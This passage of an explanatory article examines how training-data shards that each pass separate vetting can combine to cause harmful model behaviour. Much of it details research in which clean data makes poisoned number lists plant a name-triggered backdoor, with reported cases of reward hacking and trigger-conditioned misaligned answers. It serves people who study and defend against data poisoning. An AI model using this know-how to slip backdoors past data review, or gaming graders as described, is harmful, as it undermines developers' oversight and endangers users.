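# Harmful training effects from combinations of individually harmless data

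## How training data is vetted in parts, and what a combination effect is

A combination effect is a change in a trained model's behaviour that several datasets produce together and that is not the sum of their separate effects. The idea matters most for large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers draw training data for these models from dozens of sources and usually check each source separately. If the harm comes from the combination, every source can pass its check and the model can still misbehave.

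Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model predicts its training text well. Developers first pretrain a model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller, chosen dataset, often questions paired with the answers they want. Most experiments on harmful training effects use fine-tuning because a run takes little enough compute to repeat.

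A shard is one part of a training set, such as a source, a file or a batch, that somebody checks as a unit. The union is all the shards under review joined together. The reviewer is whoever has to judge the union before the main training run starts.

### The usual checks

A reviewer can vet a shard in roughly three ways. In inspection, a person, a keyword filter or another language model checks its contents. Scoring assigns a number to every example. In trial training, the reviewer trains a small or short-lived model on the shard and looks at how it behaves.

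*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's account of its open language models, describes a pipeline that uses all of these methods. For a collection of academic PDFs, the team used language models to check the opening of each document for private information, and human annotators to identify which kinds of document should be left out. A classifier gave every web document a quality score, and the team sorted the web text by topic and score into 480 buckets. For trial training, they ran "microanneals", in which they trained a model briefly on 5 billion tokens from a candidate source mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared the result with a run on web text alone. They tested 25 maths sources in 80 such runs and kept five.

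Those quality scores rate how useful a document is. A reviewer worried about harm wants to know how much each example contributes to some behaviour of the trained model. Measuring this is called per-example attribution, and its best-known tool is the influence function, which uses gradients to estimate how adding or removing an example would change what the trained model does. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simfluence* that the well-known methods share the simplifying assumption that a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences. They also report that this assumption fails in real training because examples can be redundant and because the order in which the model sees them matters.

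Inspection can also miss data that changes a model's behaviour. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used fine-tuning sets that people and language models had screened for visible links to a target such as pandas or Ronald Reagan. A keyword search and a GPT-4o judge both found no such links. Fine-tuning the open model Qwen3-14B on the Reagan set raised the rate at which it named Reagan as its favourite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%.

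That is alarming, but the only failure was in reading the data. A trial run on that one shard would have exposed the problem in an afternoon. With a combination effect, each shard passes both the reading and its own trial run, even though training on the shards together causes harm.

### Why anyone checks in parts

Training data is vetted in parts mostly because it arrives in parts. The mix for Olmo 3's midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, has 24 sources. They come from different places under different licences, and the team finished the PDFs well after everything else. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) report that while building three generations of Olmo they kept adding, removing, revising and splitting datasets, and had to work out the proportions again after each change. Their test of the problem covers five such updates and ends with 64 separate domains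 of data.

Cost also favors handling data in parts. When an update touches only some domains, their fix is to freeze the relative proportions of the rest and recompute only what changed. This keeps 95% of the gain from recomputing everything and needs 74% fewer trial runs. It is sensible engineering, but they also work out when it fails. One condition is strong coupling between the frozen domains and the recomputed ones, meaning that both affect the same downstream tasks. A combination effect between an old shard and a new one is a form of coupling that nobody was looking for, and the old shard was judged clean before the new one was added.

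Then there is the volume of text that AI systems now write. *Olmo 3* labels 20 of its 24 midtraining sources synthetic, which mostly means that a language model wrote or rewrote them, and by the token counts they make up about 58% of the mix. One of these sources, multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini made out of Reddit threads, contributes 101 million documents. Nobody is going to read those. (Nor can a reviewer always assume that whatever wrote them had no purpose of its own.)

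Alongside the microanneals, the Olmo team ran five rounds of what they call integration tests to see how the sources performed together. These were full training runs on candidate mixes of 100 billion tokens. But a new source generally got into those mixes by doing well in a microanneal, and the microanneal results they report are gains in maths, code and question answering. A source that raised maths scores but had a harmful effect when combined with other sources would have looked fine at that stage.

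A forecast made before the main training run can help a reviewer in several ways. *TuneAhead* (2026), which deals with ordinary performance, lists deciding whether to go ahead with an expensive run, ranking candidate datasets, and diagnosing what is wrong with a bad dataset. For harmful behaviour, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a further reason in *Alignment Forecasting*. They argue that it is better never to create a misaligned model, because the usual remedy is more safety training, and repeated rounds can overfit to the tests that found the problem or even train the model to hide it. They add that AI systems increasingly run fine-tuning experiments themselves, and when no human is involved, nobody can catch a bad model afterwards.

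Wang and colleagues distinguish forecasting what a whole dataset will do to a given model from forecasting what a single example will contribute. They attempt the first and leave the second for later. Adding up forecasts for single examples can give the wrong answer for the whole dataset, because the sum can miss effects that examples have only in combination.

### Writing the effect down

For a chosen harmful behaviour and a way to measure it, the behaviour score v(S) is the measured rate of that behaviour in a model trained on a set of shards S. The measurement can be simple. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) gave each fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests and counted the share it fulfilled. The *Alignment Forecasting* benchmark uses 200 multiple-choice questions per type of failure, each with one misaligned option,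 and counts how often the model picks that option over 20 tries. Its designers acknowledge that this is a proxy for how a model behaves in open conversation, and the same caution applies to any v.

With d shards there are 2^d possible sets S, counting the empty one. For Olmo 3's 24 sources that comes to 16,777,216. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, show that any assignment of scores to those sets, however strange, has exactly one multilinear expansion:

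v(S) = c₀ + (one term for each shard in S) + (one term for each pair in S) + (one term for each triple in S) + …

The constant c₀ is v of the empty set, the rate with none of the shards. The term for shard A is what A does alone:

c(A) = v(A) − c₀

The term for a pair is whatever remains after the constant and both single terms:

c(A,B) = v(A,B) − v(A) − v(B) + c₀

Likewise, the term for three shards is what remains of their score after subtracting the terms for all smaller subsets of them, and so on up to a single term for all d shards. There are 2^d scores and 2^d terms, so this restates the scores without assuming anything about how training works.

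An additive forecast keeps only the constant and the single-shard terms, which amounts to assuming that each shard adds the same amount whatever else is in the set. Summing per-example scores gives an additive forecast, and so does a linear datamodel (a datamodel is a fitted function that predicts a model's behaviour from which parts of the data it was trained on). The combination effect of the union is v(union) minus the additive forecast. This difference equals the sum of all the pair, triple and larger terms.

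The interaction degree of v is the size of the largest group of shards with a non-zero term. If the degree is one, the additive forecast is exact. If it is two, a reviewer who knows the effect of every shard and every pair can work out the effect of any combination. Heidari and colleagues work through a stylised case in which a model can answer a benign reasoning question only if every shard in a certain group was in its training set. The same arithmetic applies to harm. If a behaviour appears only when four particular shards are all present, the degree is four and every lower term is zero, so each shard, pair and set of three passes when tested without the rest. A reviewer who tested all 276 pairs among 24 sources would not detect the behaviour.

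In practice, no measured v has exactly low degree, because measurement error gives every term a small nonzero value. The useful question is how many shards must be considered together before the remainder is no larger than the measurement error.

### Two shards

The following invented example is as simple as possible. The last column gives the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), for use later.

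| Shards in the training set | Harmful answers | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | −3.89 |
| A only | 3% | −3.48 |
| B only | 3% | −3.48 |
| A and B | 40% | −0.41 |

A and B each add one point to the baseline, so the additive forecast for the union is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4%. The measured rate is 40%. The pair term is 40 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 36 points, which is the whole combination effect because there are only two shards. Epidemiologists use the same sum for two risk factors for a disease and call it the interaction contrast, as *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* explains.

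The effect of shard A has two different values here. Adding A on its own raises the rate by 1 point, while removing it from the union lowers the rate by 37 points, from 40% to 3%. Trial training on a part measures the first value, but a reviewer about to train on everything needs the second. The two are equal when v is additive, which may be why people easily forget that they are different quantities.

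Training on A and B together may cause more harm than training on A alone because it involves more training, not because the two shards interact. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned on general instruction data with the safety-related questions removed, and harmfulness either rose or stayed at its raised level as training continued past the first pass through the data. If harm grows faster than in proportion to the amount of fine-tuning, any two shards will appear to interact. The control is to train on A for as many steps as the union would get. If that also gives 40%, the result doesn't depend on anything specific to B. Microanneals include a similar control, a web-only run of the same length.

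### The number depends on the scale

Thirty-six points sounds like a fact about A and B. It is partly a fact about percentage points.

The same sum can be done in log-odds, a scale that statisticians like for rates because it has no floor at 0% and no ceiling at 100%. Each shard alone raises the log-odds from −3.89 to −3.48, a step of about 0.42. Two such steps from the baseline give −3.06, or a rate of about 4.5%. This forecast is only slightly higher than the earlier 4% and still far too low. The interaction is about 2.65 in log-odds, which means that the actual odds of a harmful answer are about 14 times the forecast odds.

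If the baseline stays at 2%, but each shard alone gives 20% and the two together give 75%, the interaction in percentage points is 75 − 20 − 20 + 2 = 37, slightly larger than in the first example. In log-odds it is about zero, because adding the increase from 2% to 20% a second time gives almost exactly 75%. Whether there is a combination effect therefore depends on the scale.

Other sciences have long debated how interactions depend on the scale of measurement. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper about yes-or-no judgements, notes that two factors that simply add on one scale may interact on another. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested whether genetic variants affect height differently in men and women. The interaction is highly significant when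 height is measured in centimetres (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁹), but no longer significant when they take the logarithm of height (p = 0.09). This is because a variant that makes people 1% taller adds more centimetres to the taller sex. Across 32 traits, they found 188 significant interactions with sex, 46% of which disappeared under some power transformation of the trait.

Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps the order of the values. Costantino and colleagues give the example of the exclusive-or pattern, where a factor raises the outcome in one setting and lowers it in another. No such rescaling can undo that change of sign. The two-shard example is different, since A raises the rate whether or not B is present, but its interaction is still hard to remove. It stays positive under every power transformation in the range Costantino and colleagues tried, from −1 to 2, and removing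 it takes a power of about −1.7. That scale is unsuitable for reviewing data because it makes the jump from 3% to 40% no larger than the step from 2% to 3%.

What should a reviewer use, then? Percentage points, I would think most people would answer, since users meet harmful answers and not log-odds.

*Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical studies, warns that neither the additive nor the multiplicative model points to a particular mechanism. The same is true for training data, so a large pair term is only a reason to look for a mechanism. The choice of scale matters less when both shards look clean alone, as in the table, because every sensible scale gives a forecast of 4% or 5%. The second example would not have misled anyone, because a shard that produces 20% harmful answers fails its own trial run.

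### What random seeds do to it

A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on two instruction datasets, five times each, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained for four passes through the data had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Some of that difference comes from the test, because the model's answers are sampled at random, and repeated tests of the same model also gave different scores.

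A spread of nine points would not hide a 36-point interaction, but it would hide many smaller ones. The pair term combines four measured rates, so if each rate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the pair term's error has a standard deviation of 6 points. A triple needs eight rates, which raises this to about 8.5 points. Seed noise is probably smaller around 3% than around 75%, where rates have more room to vary, but small rates rest on few harmful answers. On a test of 440 prompts, 2% is about nine harmful answers and 3% is about thirteen, which is too small a difference to show whether shard A has any effect.

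Averaging over seeds helps but requires many more training runs. Using five seeds each for the baseline, every single shard and every pair among 24 sources takes 1,505 runs, which still don't test any triples.

### Less than the sum, more than the sum

Interactions can be positive or negative. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time at baseline, 40% after training on either shard C or shard D alone, and 41% after training on both. The additive forecast is 78%, and the pair term is 41 − 40 − 40 + 2 = −37. The shards are redundant, because adding the second has little further effect. Guu and colleagues class this as a submodular interaction, in which the combined effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

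Their own illustration uses loss, the measure of a model's error that training pushes down. Two examples each cut the loss in half. Starting from 100, the first brings it to 50 and the second to 25, so whichever comes second removes only half as much. (Take logarithms and the two effects add perfectly. The scale again.)

Redundant harm is easy to notice, because C and D each fail their trial runs, but it is hard to clean up. A reviewer who removes C from the union sees the rate fall only from 41% to 40%, and may conclude that C is harmless. Per-example scores can mislead in the same way. Influence functions, as Guu and colleagues describe them, split credit evenly among redundant examples, so a hundred examples that teach the same important lesson can each rank below one example that teaches a trivial but unique lesson.

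Complementarity is the opposite, where the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects, as with A and B. *Simfluence* calls this supermodular. It is the dangerous case for anyone who vets data in parts, because the forecast is too low.

Redundancy and complementarity can occur together. Heidari and colleagues describe a case where a behaviour needs one shard from each of two pairs, either 1 or 2 together with either 3 or 4. Shards 1 and 2 are redundant with each other, and each is complementary to 3 and to 4. Any of four combinations is therefore enough to produce the behaviour. The interaction degree is four, and the expansion has nine terms, some positive and some negative. If a reviewer discovers that 1 and 3 are a bad combination and removes shard 1, the behaviour can still occur because 2 and 3 remain.

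### Two questions for the reviewer

"Is this data safe?" can mean either "Is this fixed union of shards, in these proportions, safe to train on?" or "Would some mixture drawn from these shards be unsafe?"

For a fixed union, the only unknown is one number, v(union), which can be measured by training on the union, without any expansion. The only difficulty is cost, because the reviewer is supposed to approve that training run before it happens, and any less expensive method only forecasts the result.

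The question about mixtures covers more than the 2^d possible sets, because a mix also has proportions. *Olmix* describes a mix as a list of shares, one for each domain. *Olmo 3* gives an example in which the best-scoring 5% of web text is included seven times and the bottom 40% is left out. Two shards that are harmless together at one ratio might be harmful at another.

A clean union settles the wider question only if v is monotone, meaning that adding shards never removes an existing harmful effect. This may not always hold. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on ordinary data, the rate at which it named New York City as its favourite place fell from 75.8% to 0.8%. That behaviour was harmless, but added data can presumably remove harmful behaviour too. Suppose A and B together produce a harmful effect 40% of the time, and adding a third shard, E, lowers that to 3%. The union of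 all three correctly passes, but if E is later dropped over a licensing problem, a model trained on the remaining data would show the effect 40% of the time.

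## Clean data that makes poisoned data take effect

Shards A and B in the two-shard example were inventions, but real pairs like them exist. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, paired a shard of poisoned examples, which they chose to induce an unwanted trait, with a shard of clean examples of the same kind but without the trait. A model trained on the poisoned shard alone learned little or nothing of the trait. When they added the clean shard, the model learned it well, but showed it only on prompts with a particular feature, the trigger. Researchers call hidden behaviour of this kind a backdoor. (The title is a joke about homeopathy, a pseudoscience in which diluting a remedy supposedly makes it stronger.)

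In the new experiments, clean data does the damage, whereas most people would expect it to weaken a poison or, at worst, do nothing. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports a case in which extra clean data gave no protection. About 250 malicious documents were enough for a backdoor in models of 600 million and of 13 billion parameters, although the larger model trained on over 20 times as much data.

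Several examples rely on subliminal learning, in which one model (the teacher) passes a trait to another (the student) through training data that has no visible connection with the trait. Both must start from the same original model. For example, a student trained on lists of numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for owls can acquire that preference.

### Number lists that teach German

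The teacher in the main experiment was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, instructed to answer only in German. Each prompt introduced the user as Michael, gave a few numbers and asked for more. The team kept only replies that were plain lists of 5 to 10 whole numbers, and threw out lists containing numbers with strong associations, such as 13 or 666. The poisoned shard therefore contains no German. For the clean shard, Qwen3-8B answered similar requests without the German instruction, from users with other names or no name.

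They then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on the lists and tested the models on ten conversational questions, such as a request for a short story. They asked each question five times under the name Michael, five times under each of four other names, and five times with no name. Speaking German is a harmless stand-in for a harmful trait, chosen because a language classifier can detect it easily.

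After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the student never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everybody else in English. The rate rose with the number of clean lists. In the same kind of test, the rate for Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model, went from 0% to 98.7%.

The team also held the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The German rate was 0% with no poison, 58.7% at 30% poison, and 0% again when every list was poisoned. A second set of runs, with newly generated lists and one small change to the training settings, also gave 0% at both ends, but the rate at 30% poison was only 36.7% and the peak moved to 35% poison. The exact shape of the curve is therefore not reliable.

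Other traits behaved similarly. Spanish and French teachers produced peaks of 27.3% and 32.7%. The student's preference for owls rose by 0.4 points when it trained only on 10,000 lists from an owl-loving teacher, and by 49.8 points when 100,000 clean lists were added. One student learned a different language for each of five names, but all five worked only when the names suited the languages (Pierre for French, Dmitri for Russian). With ordinary American names, only German and French worked.

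### The size of the interaction

In the notation of the last section, the German case looks like this:

| Shards in the training set | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| 100,000 clean lists | 0% |
| Both | 72.0% |

Two of the zeros are inferences. One is the 0% for 100,000 clean lists, which is a safe guess because Clarke and colleagues report 0% for both 30,000 and 1,000,000. The other is for the untrained Qwen3-8B, which presumably answers English small talk in English.

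The additive forecast is 0%, and the pair term is 72 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 72 points. Here the choice of scale makes no difference. If the first three rates are equal, the forecast equals the baseline on every scale that keeps the order of the values, and no such scale can make 72% equal to 0%. (The zero for the poisoned shard rests on 150 answers, so a true rate of 1% or so could be hiding in it. That doesn't save the forecast.)

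Removing either shard from the union lowers the rate by the full 72 points. Because the clean lists and the poisoned ones have the same measured effect, removing one shard at a time doesn't show which one is poisoned.

Testing the pair would have exposed the problem, but only because the clean lists were all in one large shard. If they had been split into twenty shards of 5,000, a reviewer testing pairs would have seen twenty weak or doubtful signals, none near 72%. In one of the runs with 5,000 clean lists, the German rate never rose above 14.0%, and that student also failed a check that its answers made sense.

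### More training, or more poison?

Adding 100,000 examples to the 5,000 poisoned lists also means much more training, which is the confound discussed in the last section. So the team trained on the poisoned lists alone for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture took, and still got 0%. They ran this check only at the two ends of the curve, which leaves a small gap in the evidence.

A shortage of poisoned data doesn't explain the result either. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, German answers reached at most 4.0% in any run, and they were about as common for names absent from the training data as for Michael. Here, the poisoned data looks safest when a model trains on it alone. This is a concern for reviewers, because training on a suspect shard undiluted seems like the cautious way to test it.

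The student also did not need to train on the same poisoned lists repeatedly. Runs that used each of 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists only once ended at 84.0%.

The effect does depend on the trigger. When the team removed the names from every prompt in nine versions of the experiment, the German rate was 0% in all nine, including some where it had been above 90%. A forum post, *can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning*, describes a related case in which a student trained on a backdoored teacher's outputs, without the trigger, picked up the behaviour weakly. The behaviour appeared on every prompt, so a trait of this kind is at least visible in a trial run.

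### Birds, reward hacking and digits

The bird-names experiment tests whether homeopathic learning occurs outside subliminal learning, since it has no teacher model. Its 208 poisoned answers are bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on such names gave it a general 19th-century persona. Clarke and colleagues put "Michael" in front of each poisoned request. The clean examples were the same requests from James or Alice, answered with names from the same book that are still in use.

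When trained on 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave 19th-century answers to Michael 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised the rate to 71.9%. Gemma's rate with the clean examples added was 77.3%. James and Alice still almost always got modern answers.

Those rates are probably too high, because the language model that scored the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 of the answers it had counted in a related set of Gemma runs, and only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. The rest mostly contained archaic or historical fragments. If the same proportion held for Qwen's 71.9%, the real rate would be near 40%. The 8.1% would presumably shrink as well, but the rise would still be large.

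The experiment more relevant to a reviewer worried about harm uses inoculation prompting, a safety technique for training data that contains some bad behaviour. The developer adds a prompt that requests the behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request and doesn't show it when nobody asks. Anthropic found that the prompts that draw out a behaviour most strongly before training also inoculate best against it. But its study covered only supervised fine-tuning, and the technique requires the developer to know the unwanted behaviour in advance. In some cases, it also made models more willing to comply with harmful prompts.

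An inoculation prompt also appears in all the bad examples and none of the good ones, just as a trigger does.

The poisoned examples in this experiment were tasks with answers that game the marking scheme, known as reward hacking. One task is marked on the density of technical terms in a definition, and the answer is a string of technical terms. Every poisoned example included a prompt telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own honest answers to other tasks from the same collection, given under an ordinary assistant prompt. Every training set had 970 examples, so adding clean examples meant removing poisoned ones.

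After training on 970 poisoned examples, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. Replacing four-fifths (776) of the poisoned examples with clean ones raised the rate to 15.7%. In one of the resulting answers, the model wrote to a worried relative that a small child who might have swallowed a button battery would be fine because button batteries are safe to swallow. Under the assistant prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%, so the harm depended on the prompt.

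This effect is much smaller than the German one. The 6.7% and 15.7% figures each come from the best of five checkpoints in a run, but the 4.3% doesn't. Students trained only on clean examples reach 5.4% when the checkpoint is chosen the same way, so the poison alone adds about one point. Adding the separate effects predicts a rate of 6.7 + 5.4 − 4.3 = 7.8%, or 8.4% if they are added in log-odds. The measured 15.7% is about twice either prediction. The predictions are rough because the poisoned part of the mixture is smaller than the poisoned set tested alone. A system prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but didn't mention a grading script also elicited some of the misalignment, at a rate of 9.5%.

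Number lists can also transmit misalignment. The team trained a teacher to be misaligned when the user was Michael and to behave normally otherwise, then had it write both shards. Students trained on 300,000 of its lists for Michael, with no clean lists, gave misaligned answers to Michael 13.5% of the time, and about as often to other users. When the 300,000 lists included both lists for Michael and clean lists, the highest rate for Michael across mixtures was 74.6%. With clean lists from the original Qwen3-8B instead of the teacher, the highest rate was 33.6%.

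When the lists were being generated, only 23% of this teacher's replies to Michael passed the format checks, compared with 77% of its replies to everybody else. This gap is a possible warning sign, but a reviewer who receives only the finished shard would miss it because the shard leaves out the rejected replies.

The last experiment used a small network trained to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, instead of a language model. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned it on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7, along with 2,000 correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Afterwards the network classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4 to the fine-tuning data raised that rate to 60.5%, but the network still classified almost none of these digits as 7 without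 the patch. Adding 9,000 more pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate from 9.8% to 6.2%. All runs had the same number of steps, so the network trained on each poisoned picture about 8 times with the 9,000 added pictures, compared with 38 times without them.

This is good evidence that the effect is general, but it does little to show that a reviewer would miss it. The labels are plainly wrong, and the poison alone made the network classify 83.5% of unpatched 0s to 4s as 7, which any accuracy test would catch.

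### Which clean data does it

Clean data is best at making the poison take effect when it closely resembles the poison. Replacing all the clean number lists with Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, lowered the German rate to 0%. Replacing half of them lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% when the original model wrote the answers to the instructions, and to 10.4% when the answers came from Alpaca itself. General instructions also had no effect in the bird experiment. The most effective clean data there was the modern names of the same birds, which gave a rate of 60.1% in a training set of 5,000, compared with about 40% for names of other birds.

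The reward-hacking experiment suggests that clean data can supply the contrast without being a near copy of the poison. With Alpaca as the clean data, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 9.7%, compared with 6.7% for poison alone. Coding instructions gave 8.8%, science and logic questions 7.6%, and school maths problems 6.0%. These differences are small, but Alpaca is very ordinary fine-tuning data, and a reviewer would be unlikely to think of pairing it with a suspect shard.

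Earlier studies of subliminal learning found that clean data weakens it. In one by Schrodi and colleagues, cited by Clarke and colleagues, the trait almost stopped passing to the student when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. The difference is probably the trigger, which lets the student fit both the poisoned and the clean examples. When nothing in the prompts separates the two, the clean examples contradict the poisoned ones.

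A minimum number of poisoned lists is also necessary. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists gave a German rate of 0% at the end of training, 500 gave 18.0% and 1,500 gave 70.0%. The threshold seems to be related to batches, the groups of examples a model processes before each update. Each batch in these runs held 128 lists, and the trait appeared when the average batch contained roughly one poisoned list.

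As a result, too much clean data can suppress the poison's effect again. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest German rate was 16% in both runs with 50,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% in the runs with 200,000. The behaviour score is not monotone in this setting, because removing three-quarters of the clean data can restore the backdoor.

### A regression that behaves the same way

In the poisoned shard, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the shard alone doesn't determine which of them the trait belongs to. Clean data has its effect because it contains the task without the trait, which rules the task out. Psychologists have found the same pattern in animal conditioning. If a strong cue and a weak cue always appear together before a reward, the animal may learn mainly the strong one. If the strong cue is then presented without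 the reward, the animal responds more to the weak one.

Clarke and colleagues turn this into a ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Call the full strength of the trait 1. Let T be the part of it that the student credits to the task and L the part that it credits to the trigger. Leaving random noise aside, the student chooses T and L to minimise

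n_p(1 − T − L)² + (a + q·n_c)T² + cL²

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, where the two parts should add up to 1. Each clean example pushes T towards zero, with a weight q that is 1 if its task matches the poisoned one exactly and 0 if the tasks have nothing in common. The constant a is the penalty for changing the model's response to the task, and c is the penalty for changing its response to the trigger. Since the task shapes the whole prompt and the trigger is a single name, a small adjustment to the task feature changes the response a lot, so a is much smaller than c.

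At the minimum, (a + q·n_c)T = cL. In other words, the credit goes mostly to whichever feature meets less resistance. Solving for L gives the published formula:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Chat prompts may contain the name Michael but never the number task. So L is the share of the trait that can appear in conversation, and any part that the student associates with the task does not appear there.

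The authors illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. With 100,000 perfectly matching clean examples, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76. The whole trait divides as follows:

| Training set | Credited to the task | Credited to the trigger (L) | Not learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
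| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.23 |

With the poison alone, the student learns nearly all of the trait but associates it with the wrong thing. Adding more poison doesn't correct this, because the 30 in the denominator is c/a, which doesn't depend on n_p. With 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is still 0.03.

The match between 0.76 and the measured 72.0% doesn't support the formula, because the authors chose the constants for illustration. Also, L is a share of the trait's strength, and they assume only that this strength rises and falls with the rate of German answers.

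The formula reproduces the general shape of the results. L grows with n_c towards a ceiling of 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the amount of poison. With 400 poisoned examples, the ceiling is about 0.21, however much clean data is added. Unrelated data has q = 0, so it drops out of the formula. When the total amount of data is fixed, L peaks at an intermediate share of poison, approximately √q/(1 + √q).

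The last expression can be roughly checked against the observed peaks. For perfectly matching clean data, the peak should be at 50% poison. The German peaks at 30% and 35% would need a q of about 0.2 or 0.3, and the bird-name peaks, at roughly 15% poison or less, would need 0.03 or below. That seems very low for clean examples that use the same requests and take their answers from the same book. But nobody has measured q separately, so it can be set low enough to fit these peaks, and the shape of the hump is weaker support for the formula than it looks.

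Measurements inside the student models support this account better. The German instruction shifts the internal state of the original Qwen3-8B by 736 in the model's own units, and Clarke and colleagues measured how far each student had moved in the same direction. A student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone had moved slightly towards German on every prompt, by 100 for Michael and 51 for other names, but never answered in German. A student trained on 5,000 of those lists plus 100,000 clean ones had moved by 600 for Michael, while its shift for other names was nearly at right angles to that direction. These results are roughly what the account predicts, but they cover only two students.

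Several results don't fit the formula. Under the formula, L stays near zero for poison alone, yet Gemma answered Michael in German at an average best rate of 76.0% after training only on 100,000 poisoned lists. L also rises when both shards grow, but in the misaligned-teacher experiment, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists gave 70% misaligned answers, while 150,000 of each gave 26%. The formula doesn't include batches, so it can't explain why too much clean data weakens the poison's effect.

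It also does not account for the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the model. The German experiment worked with AdamW, which adapts its step size to each parameter, but with plain gradient descent the student never answered Michael in German. In the bird experiment, plain gradient descent passed on a weak persona that appeared for every name. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that those runs may have been too short.

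### Where the evidence is thin

Poisoned data often takes effect without clean data. Besides the large Gemma runs, 30,000 poisoned lists were enough for both models when the team inserted the name Michael after the teacher had written its lists. Risky financial advice, a dataset from earlier work on misalignment, also made Qwen3-8B misaligned without clean data. Adding clean data confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger, and the team found no homeopathic learning with that dataset. Trial training on each shard would catch all of these cases. Clean data determines whether the poison takes effect only in a middle range, which for Qwen3-8B runs from about 500 poisoned lists to more than 100,000.

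Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) say in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, the blog post that accompanies the paper, that they showed the effect in small models on datasets they had constructed. Apart from the digit network, they used two models, with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Nobody has tried pretraining, or full fine-tuning of a larger model. Nearly all the runs used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Gemma did learn the German backdoor when the team trained all its parameters, but in 6 of 9 such runs it later lost the backdoor completely. That happened in none of the 9 comparable LoRA runs, though the learning rates differed.

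Most of the experiments also use one trigger, "Michael", and the team didn't test similar names, so the results don't show whether "Michelle" would trigger the same behavior in the student.

No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared since the work came out on 10 November 2026. The authors had Claude, Anthropic's model, reproduce every result from scratch using the descriptions of the experiments. This is a useful check that the descriptions are complete, but a weaker check on the findings, because Claude could also see the results.

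Clarke and colleagues suggest two ways the effect might arise unintentionally. First, a developer might train one model on the outputs of several specialist models, one of which has an unwanted trait. That specialist's subject would then act as the trigger, and the others' outputs would supply the clean data. To prevent this, Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising whatever identifies each source before mixing, but they have not tested it. Second, a developer might put an inoculation prompt on the bad examples and leave it off similar good ones. Only this second way has been tested, in the experiment in which misalignment rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

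## Other ways harmless parts produce harmful training

Homeopathic learning needs a poisoned shard and a clean one that resembles it, but a union of shards can also be harmful without that contrast. The shards may contain separate clues to one hidden fact, or each may contain too little poisoned data to have any effect alone. They may also belong to different stages of training, where the data in one stage changes the effect of the data in the next. Researchers have measured the combination effect for training stages and come close to measuring it for small amounts of poisoned data, but for scattered clues it is still an inference.

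### Clues scattered across documents

A developer can try to keep a dangerous fact out of a model by deleting every training document that states it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested in *Connecting the Dots* whether a model could still work out a fact from hints in the remaining documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on distances and compass directions between known cities and five places identified only by code names. "City 50337" was Paris, but no document stated this. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, and every distance included a random error of up to 200 km.

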